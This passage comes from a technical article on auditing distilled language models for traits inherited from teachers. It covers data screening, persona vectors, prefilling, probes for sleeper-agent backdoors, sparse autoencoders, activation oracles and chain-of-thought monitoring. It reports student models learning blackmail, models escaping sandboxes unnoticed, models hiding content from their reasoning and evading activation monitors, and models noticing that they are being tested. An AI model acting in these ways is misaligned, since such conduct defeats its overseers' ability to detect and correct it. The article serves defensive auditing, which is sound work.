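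The student trained on Gemini's answers showed date confusion and blackmail, while the one trained on Olmo's answers largely did not. Across the three named teachers, a student's scores roughly followed its teacher's. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own training prompts to Olmo's, and after that it hardly mattered which model wrote the answers. The team suspect either a gap in Gemini's prompts or frustrated answers that occur only on those prompts, but they did not investigate either possibility.

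### Replacing answers worked and deleting them didn't

A judge then picked out the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and the 540 where either answer involved role-play. The team trained four more students for each group. The date group had the following effect on date confusion, and the role-play group had the same effect on blackmail.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
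|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged by the deletion |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Still absent |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the same examples barely changed it. The team describe this as related behaviour taking the place of what was deleted.

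Some invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose a student doubts the date whenever the contributions from its training data add up to a positive number. Gemini's answers to the date prompts contribute +5 and its other answers +2, while Olmo's contribute −6 and −2. Training on all of Gemini's answers gives +7, so the student doubts the date. Deleting the date prompts leaves +2, so the doubt remains. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's gives $2-6=-4$, so the doubt disappears. Combining Gemini's date answers with Olmo's other answers gives $5-2=+3$, so the doubt appears. In this example, deletion removes the largest source of the doubt but adds nothing to offset the remaining +2.

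The team call these groups of prompts both sufficient and necessary for the traits. They are necessary only in the sense that replacing their answers removes the trait. The trait survives without those prompts, so Gemini's answers to the other 9,000 or so prompts must also be able to produce it. An inspector who traces a trait to a few hundred examples may not have found its only source.

When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while it took fewer of Gemini's answers to increase blackmail. Almost every subset they tried also affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased it. Those were prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, that one of the two models refused to answer.

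They think Gemini blackmails in this test because it is inclined to play a role, and that the student inherits this inclination. If so, a judge screening for blackmail, threats or coercion could miss every example that causes the behaviour. To catch them, the inspector would first have to guess that role-play is connected to blackmail.

Olmo is an imperfect comparison for blackmail because it almost never noticed that blackmail was an option, so its low score may reflect a lack of ability. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers is better evidence because it noticed the option only slightly less often than the other students. When it did notice, it was the least likely of them to choose blackmail.

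### Which explanations remain

The Google DeepMind team doubt that this is subliminal learning, because that normally requires a shared base model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The effects don't look like simple copying either, since students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often.

The argument from different starting weights is weaker for prose than for number lists, because everyday answers have passed a liking for Catholicism from one model family to another even after filtering. Faint hints in those answers may have carried the preference, and Gemini's answers could contain such hints too.

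One remaining explanation is that many answers may show the trait too mildly for a judge to flag, but together they may teach it. Another is the persona selection model, the idea that a model in training adopts whatever character would plausibly have written all the answers in its training data. Deleting the answers about dates leaves thousands of others by the same character, and doubting the date may be part of that character. In one version of this idea, the student identifies the character as Gemini and infers its other traits from pretraining text about Gemini. The team think a single "Gemini-ness" is unlikely, since the three traits responded so differently to the same changes.

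For negative emotion, the training prompts may never show the model how to respond to repeated criticism, so it falls back on habits from pretraining. Such a gap can't fully explain date confusion and blackmail, because changing only the answers changed both behaviours.

A follow-up tested some of these ideas on open models, with a teacher and student from different families. Gemma 3 27B, which readily expresses distress when told it is wrong, answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. A judge removed the 1,011 examples that scored at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion, and a Qwen3.5 9B base model trained on the rest. The student still averaged 0.68 on the emotion scale, higher than a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B.

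Deleting every example flagged in any of several judge passes nearly doubled the number of deletions, to 1,988, but lowered the score only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Of the newly deleted examples, 93% had never scored above 2. This is evidence against borderline examples being responsible, but not against hints too faint for any judge to flag. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but left it just as negative. So the student didn't need to identify itself as Gemma to acquire this trait, at least.

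The blackmail result also held up, except in the Qwen base model, which didn't pick up blackmail from Gemma 4 31B's answers at all. Gemma blackmails almost every time in a version of the test where its goals conflict with the company's. Training Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model, on Gemma's answers raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

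The third experiment used a Qwen teacher that denies or evades well-documented facts about subjects censored in China. A judge found only 4 sensitive examples among the teacher's 20,000 answers. A small Llama student trained on the rest still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

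Those 660 questions covered the same subject as the test, so the honest answers may have corrected the student on that subject without removing the general disposition. The same doubt applies to the answers about dates and role-play. If a developer says it replaced the bad answers, an inspector should also test the student on related subjects that the replacements didn't cover.

### Can anyone predict the effect by reading?

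If the examples that cause a trait needn't resemble it, anyone screening the data has to predict what training on it will do. People are poor at this. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier model was right in 86% on the same datasets. Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic trained on a dataset of business skills that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest.

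Models do much worse on a harder form of the question. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted frontier models to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. The forecasts had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a case where the failure increased gets a higher score than one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

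Their own forecaster reached 0.80. It uses a model to search the dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly the examples push towards misbehaviour. A small statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the failure arose in other training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

Even this forecaster gives limited reassurance. Its accuracy was 69.7% on a test set divided equally between cases with and without an increase. Only about 22% of the original test cases had one. If the forecaster makes both kinds of error equally often, a forecast of "no increase" would be right about 89% of the time at that rate:

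$$\frac{0.78\times0.697}{0.78\times0.697+0.22\times0.303}\approx0.89.$$

Someone who always predicted "no increase" would be right 78% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to help a judge choose which of 1,000 ordinary conversations to delete. On multiple-choice tests, misalignment rose less in the four models trained on the remaining conversations than it did with other ways of editing the data, apart from one tie. The benefit was unclear in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, where training added 0.09 points of misalignment with this filtering and 0.13 without any, with overlapping error bars. Deleting half of the conversations at random led to an increase of 0.21, so deletion may not be harmless.

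### Persona vectors: score each example

Several methods use the base model to estimate a training example's effect. They can detect patterns that a reader can't see, but most of them require the inspector to name the trait in advance.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a written description of a trait and needs no other input. It generates answers with and without the trait, and subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other. The resulting direction, $v$, can steer a model, but it can also score a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$:

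$$s(x,y)=v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given on its own. An example with a strong reading along $v$ scores close to zero if the model's own answer has an equally strong reading, because training on that example would change the model little.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score independently. They built four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had a judge rate how "evil" it had become.

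The score worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the examples are close in meaning to the trait. It was much less reliable for the mathematical mistakes, where a simpler version that leaves out $y'$ sometimes failed completely. Methods that use gradients to estimate how an example would change the weights were more reliable there, but they took about 1,160 seconds per 1,000 examples, not counting a preparatory step that needs a lot of compute. The persona-vector score took 142 seconds.

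This pattern limits the score's usefulness to an inspector, because the score is most reliable on examples that an ordinary judge would also have a good chance of catching. Ranking examples can still help. On OpenAssistant, a public set of human-written conversations, full training raised a Qwen model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simpler version ranked safest raised it to 0.8, with the same gain in following instructions. But about 2% to 3% of that dataset is openly toxic, so this result doesn't test the method on hidden traits.

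### "From Data to Behavior": score the whole set

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, predict the effect of a whole dataset without training on it. They run the base model on every example, record the activation at the last token, and average these into one vector per layer, $h$. They then ask the untrained model test questions, such as its favourite animal, while adding a multiple of that vector to its activations:

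$$\tilde a=a+\alpha h,\qquad h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i.$$

The prediction is the rate at which the model now names the panda. Making this prediction took about 450 seconds on Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training.

They tested it on four datasets that people and models had already filtered to remove any reference to the target. Keyword rules and a GPT-4o judge found nothing in any of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in per cent.

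| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for the panda and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan is in the right direction but far too low. It was 22%, and the trained model named Reagan almost every time. An inspector who read 22% as a mild bias would have approved the dataset.

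The method predicted the wrong direction of change for New York City. The error is less strange because training on a normal dataset lowered the rate to 0.8%, slightly below the rate after training on the biased data. The method adds the dataset's average to the model but doesn't simulate the other effects of training. Predictions should therefore be compared with a control model trained on neutral data as well as with the model before training.

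The good results also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. An inspector who hasn't trained the model can't know which value is best, and at values of 3 or more the model often produced nonsense. Every example in the biased datasets also came from a biased source, so the signal in the average would be weaker in a real mixture, where most examples are normal. The method doesn't identify which examples are responsible.

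### Logit-linear selection: add up weak signals

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, measure how much a trait prompt $c$ raises the probability of an existing answer:

$$\Delta(x,y)=\log p(y\mid c,x)-\log p(y\mid x).$$

If $c$ is "You love owls", a positive $\Delta$ means an owl-loving model would be more likely than usual to give this answer, whatever the answer is about. When a teacher wrote the answers under $c$ and nobody filtered them, the average of $\Delta$ is the KL divergence that context distillation minimises, so it can't be negative.

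Their explanation for hidden effects relies on an approximation, $\log p(y\mid c,x)\approx\psi(x,y)\cdot\phi(c)$, in which one vector represents the example and another the prompt. It follows that

$$\Delta(x,y)\approx\psi(x,y)\cdot\big[\phi(c)-\phi(\varnothing)\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ means no prompt. Almost every example has a small positive or negative value for almost every trait. In an ordinary dataset these values may largely cancel, but in a selected one they can add up. Take 10,000 examples that each score +0.05, meaning that the prompt makes each answer about 5% more likely. Their total is 500. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about $0.05\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=5$. No single example would look suspicious to a reader or a judge.

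Aden-Ali and colleagues developed the score to select data that produces a trait. It works best on preference data, which pairs a better answer with a worse one. The score for a pair is $\Delta$ for the better answer minus $\Delta$ for the worse. Models trained on high-scoring pairs from real datasets acquired preferences, switched to a language that the data didn't contain, or took on a different persona. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, these effects persisted across models with different architectures, so using a different base model offers little protection against them.

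That success shows that the score identifies data able to carry a trait, but not how often an inspector would raise a false alarm on ordinary data or what total should cause concern. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to be less effective on plain question-and-answer data, which sequence distillation uses, because its examples are less varied and tend to pull the model towards some other behaviour.

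The inspector also needs a candidate for $c$. Hu and colleagues offer a partial solution. They confirmed that training on selected pairs strengthens the trait more than training on random pairs. Given the selected data, their search method recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. An inspector could use such a search to suggest traits, then score the dataset for each one and compare the scores with those of similar data from a clean source.

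### What a clean screen allows an inspector to say

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can misalign a model even after passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Anthropic treats that monitoring as one of several defences. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of a poisoned dataset that does little by itself. An inspector who checks each dataset separately can therefore underestimate their combined effect, and should ask for the complete mixture the student was trained on.

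A clean screen shows that a particular judge looked for a particular trait in the data and found no open examples of it. To estimate how many examples the judge could have missed, the inspector can plant known ones and measure the judge's recall $r$, the share it catches. If the true share of bad examples is $q$, the chance that the judge flags none of $n$ randomly chosen examples is about $e^{-rqn}$, which falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds $3/(rn)$.

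With a recall of 80% and 3,000 examples, the limit is 0.125%. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its distilled models, and at that limit a dataset of this size could still contain up to 1,000 bad ones. The calculation also assumes that real bad examples are as easy to recognise as the planted ones, which is optimistic if someone has tried to hide them.

Screening the data can't show that the student lacks the trait. If a screen finds examples and the developer deletes them, the inspector can report the deletion, but can't say that the deletion removed the trait until a student trained on the remaining data has been tested. If the teacher is known to have the trait, a screen that finds nothing in its answers should lower the inspector's suspicion only a little.

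## Inspect the running model through its answers and activations

An inspector can test the student model after training instead of predicting how a dataset will affect it. The student's activations may contain information that its answers leave out.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same model organisms, three kinds of model fine-tuned to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes the word. The user-gender model answers as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. The third model receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it.

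A smaller model, the auditor, had to guess each secret from a single exchange. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and gave it five guesses at the encoded instruction. Someone inspecting a distilled student may not know what to look for, so the same methods would probably succeed less often in practice. But an inspector can also hold a long conversation with the model, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that this might uncover the secrets without any special method.

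### Ask a question, or start the answer

The simplest method is to ask the model directly, but this mostly fails on these models because their training included examples of refusing to answer. Distillation doesn't normally include such examples, so students of an owl-loving teacher often name the owl when asked for their favourite animal.

An inspector who can see logits can learn more from the same question. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) subtract the log-probability of the denying reply from that of the admitting reply. Suppose a student asked about a hidden goal says "Yes" with 2% probability and "No" with 98%, while a control model says "Yes" with 0.1% probability. Both deny the goal in nearly every sample. But the difference in log-probability is about −3.9 for the student and −6.9 for the control, so the student's odds of admitting the goal are about 20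 times higher, which is a good reason to inspect it further.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. After the question "What is your secret?", the inspector might start the answer with "My secret is:". This works because a disclosure that begins with a particular opening requires two things to happen:

$$P(\text{disclosure})=P(\text{opening})\times P(\text{secret}\mid\text{opening}).$$

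Suppose a model begins one in 1,000 ordinary answers with "My secret is", and 80% of those answers go on to reveal the true secret. The model then reveals the secret this way in 0.08% of ordinary answers. Prefilling makes every answer start with "My secret is", which raises the rate to 80%.

The inspector can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation. In one example, the assistant says that it can't reveal the secret but the user could probably guess it. The inspector then starts the user's reply with "Yes, it's:" and the model completes it. The idea is that training in secrecy applies mainly to the assistant's character, so the model may be more likely to reveal the secret when it writes as someone else.

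Both methods gave the auditor a success rate of over 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, and no white-box method did as well. The two methods were much less effective on the Taboo model. Cywiński and colleagues explain that its training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, so the second factor in the formula was small too. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

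Less targeted ways of disturbing the model achieved little. Cywiński and colleagues sampled at a high temperature, added random noise to the activations, and filled the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant reveals secrets. The first two helped slightly, mostly because the less coherent text sometimes contained a clue, such as an emoji associated with one gender.

Prefilling can also create false evidence. Any model made to continue "My favourite animal is the" will name an animal, and any model made to continue "My secret is:" will probably invent a secret. The inspector should give the same opening to the base model or a control model, and look for an answer that is common only in the student. Many chat services also don't let a customer write part of the assistant's answer or leave the user's message unfinished.

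### Let it complete raw text, or automate the search

In raw text completion, the inspector leaves out the markers that separate user from assistant and gives the model the beginning of a document, such as an encyclopedia article about the model or a leaked internal memo. The model continues the document as it would have in pretraining. As with the user's turn, the reasoning is that fine-tuning mostly shaped how the assistant replies, so some of what the model learned may come out more easily elsewhere.

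Microsoft's trigger scanner begins in much the same way, by getting backdoored models to write out their poisoned training examples. Raw completion should therefore work best when the student memorised text that states or demonstrates the behaviour. A student that learned a preference from number lists will instead write more number lists. The student's encyclopedia article about itself may also be made up, so the inspector should generate it many times and compare the results with the base model's version.

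Automated prompt search leaves the choice of prompts to a program. If $y^*$ is an answer that would show the suspected behaviour, the program looks for the prompt

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \log p_\theta(y^*\mid x).$$

A prompt-search program proposes prompts, scores them, keeps the best and tries variations on those. Hu and colleagues describe two main ways to propose variations. In one, a language model sees the earlier prompts with their scores and writes new ones. In the other, the program uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would improve the score. This requires white-box access and often produces gibberish.

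A search like this needs a definition of the bad behaviour to score prompts. It also tests many prompts to find the worst, so one success is weak evidence of how the student behaves with ordinary users. The inspector should run the same search on a control model for the same number of steps. If it triggers the behaviour equally easily in both models, distillation didn't cause the weakness it found.

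### How many prompts are enough

An inspector who doesn't know what to search for can sample widely, but rare behaviours need a lot of samples. If a behaviour appears on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

An inspector therefore needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears on 1 prompt in 10,000. With 1,000 prompts the chance is 9.5%, and with 10,000 it is 63%. If a judge model reads the answers and detects the behaviour 80% of the time it appears, the inspector needs about 37,400 prompts for the same 95% chance.

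The prompts have to differ from one another. Sampling 100 answers to each of 300 prompts also gives 30,000 answers, but if only certain prompts bring out the behaviour, the chance of including one is about 3%. Repeated sampling is useful when any prompt can bring out the behaviour, but only in a small fraction of answers. In that case, logits can replace most of the sampling. If the behaviour starts with a known word, the inspector can read that word's probability directly, even if it is 0.01%.

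Finding nothing in 30,000 prompts is evidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still show it up to 100 times a day. The estimate also doesn't apply to prompts the inspector would never sample. For example, a trigger made of a particular string of five tokens will practically never appear in a random sample of ordinary questions, however large.

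### What visible reasoning can show

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student distilled on a teacher's reasoning learns to do so too. An inspector can read this reasoning, which sometimes explains the answer. If a student refuses a harmless request, its answer shows only the refusal, but its reasoning may mention the rule, the persona or the word in the prompt that led to it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but researchers across the industry worry that this may not last.

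However, a trained-in disposition can affect a model's answers without passing through its written reasoning. A student model can prefer owls without having a reason to write down. It can also copy its teacher's way of explaining answers without those explanations causing its own answers.

On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new evidence that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

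One test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also apply a fairly complicated hidden rule without mentioning it.

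In another test, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The test shows that models can omit content when instructed to, but it isn't evidence that distilled students hide their traits.

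An inspector who reads only a model's actions now misses more than before. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

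Models also react to being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. 凤凰网 also reports an OpenAI finding that agents write much less reasoning when told that they are being monitored. An inspector should therefore avoid prompts that look like tests and shouldn't tell the model that anyone will read its reasoning.

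There are reasons to expect this to get worse, and one involves distillation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how different parts of training at OpenAI affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining improves the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, which includes sequence distillation, can improve the second. Pachocki and colleagues say that both abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports direct evidence of a decline, finding that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

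If a student's reasoning states a strange rule or motive, the inspector should investigate it. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence than it was a year ago, particularly when the student is capable and the trait is simple.

### Linear probes and the sleeper agents

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The most common kind is linear. The inspector collects activations $h$ from examples with and without some property, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

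$$P(\text{property}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is high for one group and low for the other. An even simpler version skips the fitting and gets its direction by subtracting averages, as persona vectors do. Either way, once the probe exists, each new reading takes one multiplication and sum, which costs almost nothing compared with running the model.

In the best-known result, from 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They computed a direction from general pairs of contrasting examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). They then measured how far the activation at the last token of a prompt lay along that direction. The probes separated the prompts on which a model would misbehave from the others, with an AUROC above 99% according to *Why Safety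 Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026).

This was encouraging because safety training had failed to remove those same backdoors. But the researchers had created the backdoors deliberately, by training each model on many examples that sharply separated triggered prompts from all others. This may have left a much clearer mark in the activations than a trait that a student picked up by accident. The probe also checks one prompt at a time. If the inspector never gives the model the trigger, the activations should contain no sign of upcoming misbehaviour for the probe to detect.

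Evidence since then has been mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* suggests that such probes depend on a kind of internal conflict, as when a model states one thing while its activations represent another. A model without that conflict could go undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work suggesting that different kinds of deception may appear differently in a model's activations. They also cite a study by Cooney and colleagues in which probes failed to detect that a model had a hidden goal.

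Hollinsworth and colleagues then succeeded in that same setting with more data and a larger probe. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should know to be false from the transcript. Their "axial" probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested it on two model organisms that both denied having a certain goal, though only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts had the same form, so reading them couldn't show which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

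This is the strongest evidence here that activations can reveal a disposition that answers conceal. But the probe detects only statements that the model believes to be false, and someone has to ask about the right goal to get such a statement. The probe wouldn't flag a student that inherited a preference for owls and says so when asked, or one that has no accurate idea of its own disposition, because neither is lying. In those cases, the inspector would need a probe for the trait itself, and so would have to guess the trait first. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) also reports that models can be trained to evade activation monitors, including monitors not used in that training.

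### Why a good probe still raises thousands of false alarms

Since a probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, a developer might leave it running on real requests and wait. Suppose a million requests arrive and ten of them contain a trigger. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate raises

$$0.01\times999{,}990\approx10{,}000$$

false alarms. Even if it catches all ten real cases, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. With the 94% and 3% that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured, there would be about 30,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones.

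An AUROC above 99% doesn't prevent this, because the number of false alarms depends on the threshold and on how rare the real cases are. For half of the alarms to be real here, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing that a probe's rate is that low takes about 300,000 clean requests without a false alarm, by the same rule as for sampling prompts.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If a judge model reads the 10,010 flagged requests and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, about 100 false alarms remain, few enough for a person to read. This assumes that the judge and the probe make different mistakes. If both flag the same odd but harmless requests, many more false alarms will remain.

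The same probe is far more useful once the inspector suspects a particular trigger. In a test of 500 prompts with the trigger and 500 without, flagging 94% of the first group and 3% of the second would give about 470 correct alarms and 15 false ones. Probes are therefore better for checking a suspicion than for finding something rare in ordinary traffic.

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

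A linear probe tests for one property that the inspector chose in advance. Two other methods produce lists of words or concepts, which the inspector checks for anything unexpected.

The logit lens shows what the model would say if it stopped computing early. Where the model compares its final activation with each token's stored vector to get the logits, the logit lens uses the activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$:

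$$p^{(\ell)}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $W_U$ contains the stored vectors, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies before the last step. If a middle layer gives a high probability to "woman" while the model is writing that it doesn't know the user's gender, the activations contain something the answer leaves out.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few parts taken from a very large set. It approximates the activation as

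$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and nearly all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Training balances the accuracy of this sum against the number and size of the nonzero strengths. A feature often turns out to correspond to something a person can name, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

Hundreds of features can be active in one answer, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by multiplying each feature's average strength in the answer by $\ln(1/d_f)$, where $d_f$ is the fraction of tokens in general text on which the feature is active. For example, a feature with strength 2.0 that is active on half of all tokens scores $2.0\times0.69\approx1.4$. A feature with strength 0.8 that is active on one token in a thousand scores $0.8\times6.9\approx5.5$, so it ranks higher.

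Both methods helped the auditor. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods based on the logit lens were the best of these white-box tools for the encoded instruction, at 52%, and for the Taboo word, at only 4%. SAEs were the best white-box tool for the user's gender, but prefilling did better. The useful information came from the fine-tuning, since on everyday prompts, activations from the untuned base model didn't help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the base model could partly decode by itself.

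The 4% came after a change in the training data. In an earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues found that both the logit lens and SAEs could recover a Taboo word. The first draft of their larger study also reported good white-box results for this model. They then realised that training only on the secret had biased the model's activations towards it, which made the tools "unrealistically effective". When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, the word became hard to recover with white-box tools. A distilled student has usually trained on a broad mixture too, so an inspector should give more weight to the later result.

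The prompt also affects what the activations represent. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question about its secret without using the secret, so its activations may not represent it at all. To give a hint, the Taboo model has to draw on its secret word. An inspector should therefore record activations while the student does something the suspected trait would influence. For a suspected persona, the inspector could ask for advice or a story.

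An auditor still has to interpret the output of these tools. A close relative of the logit lens sometimes produced words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor. The auditor also did better with lists of tokens than with written descriptions of SAE features, since the descriptions were broader and varied in quality. Using an SAE also requires training one for the model first. An SAE trained on the base model may have no feature for something the student learned later.

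### Activation oracles

An activation oracle lets the inspector ask about activations in plain language. It is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Using one takes four steps:

1. The inspector runs the student on a prompt and records its activations, usually from a layer halfway through the model.
2. The inspector writes a question for the oracle, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", with one placeholder token in front of it for each recorded activation.
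3. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle answers in ordinary text.

The program rescales the recorded activation so that it has the same length as the oracle's own:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Without this step, a very large activation could swamp the oracle, and a very small one would have no effect.

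Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle used activations alone to answer questions about a system prompt, such as one telling the assistant to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicted the words before or after those whose activations were recorded. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, and training one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end processor. A trained oracle can also read fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

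On the models with secrets, the oracle guessed 21% of the Taboo words correctly, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method on two of the three tasks. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each task and used separate prompts to pick the better one, so they already knew what to ask about.

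At 21% accuracy, about four in five answers were wrong. Asking repeatedly with different prompts could help if the wrong answers vary and the right one recurs. It won't help if the oracle reads some words easily and always misses others. The average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the inspector could do so by first using the oracle on model organisms with known secrets.

*Activation Oracles* didn't test distilled students, but its method may work on them. The oracle learned to recognise personas from activations while the persona was in the prompt. Blank and colleagues found that training a student on an animal-loving teacher's numbers shifts its activations in roughly the same direction as the teacher's prompt does. An oracle that recognises a prompted persona might therefore also recognise one acquired through training.

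*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, so a correct answer doesn't always prove that it read something hidden. For example, if the student has just written "Ahoy", a reader could infer a pirate persona without the oracle. The inspector should record activations on text that gives no clue to the answer, and put the same question to an ordinary model given only the text. If the ordinary model gives the same answer, the activations may have contributed nothing. An inspector who has the base model can also give the oracle the difference between the base model's activations and the student's.

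### Put a subliminal trait into words

Preferences passed on through number lists are hard to detect with any of these methods, because the inspector doesn't know which trait to ask about. SALVE, a method Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, produces a description of the trait without a list of candidates. It needs the training data and a copy of the model the student started from, so it can't replace inspecting the finished student, but it can help the inspector decide what to look for.

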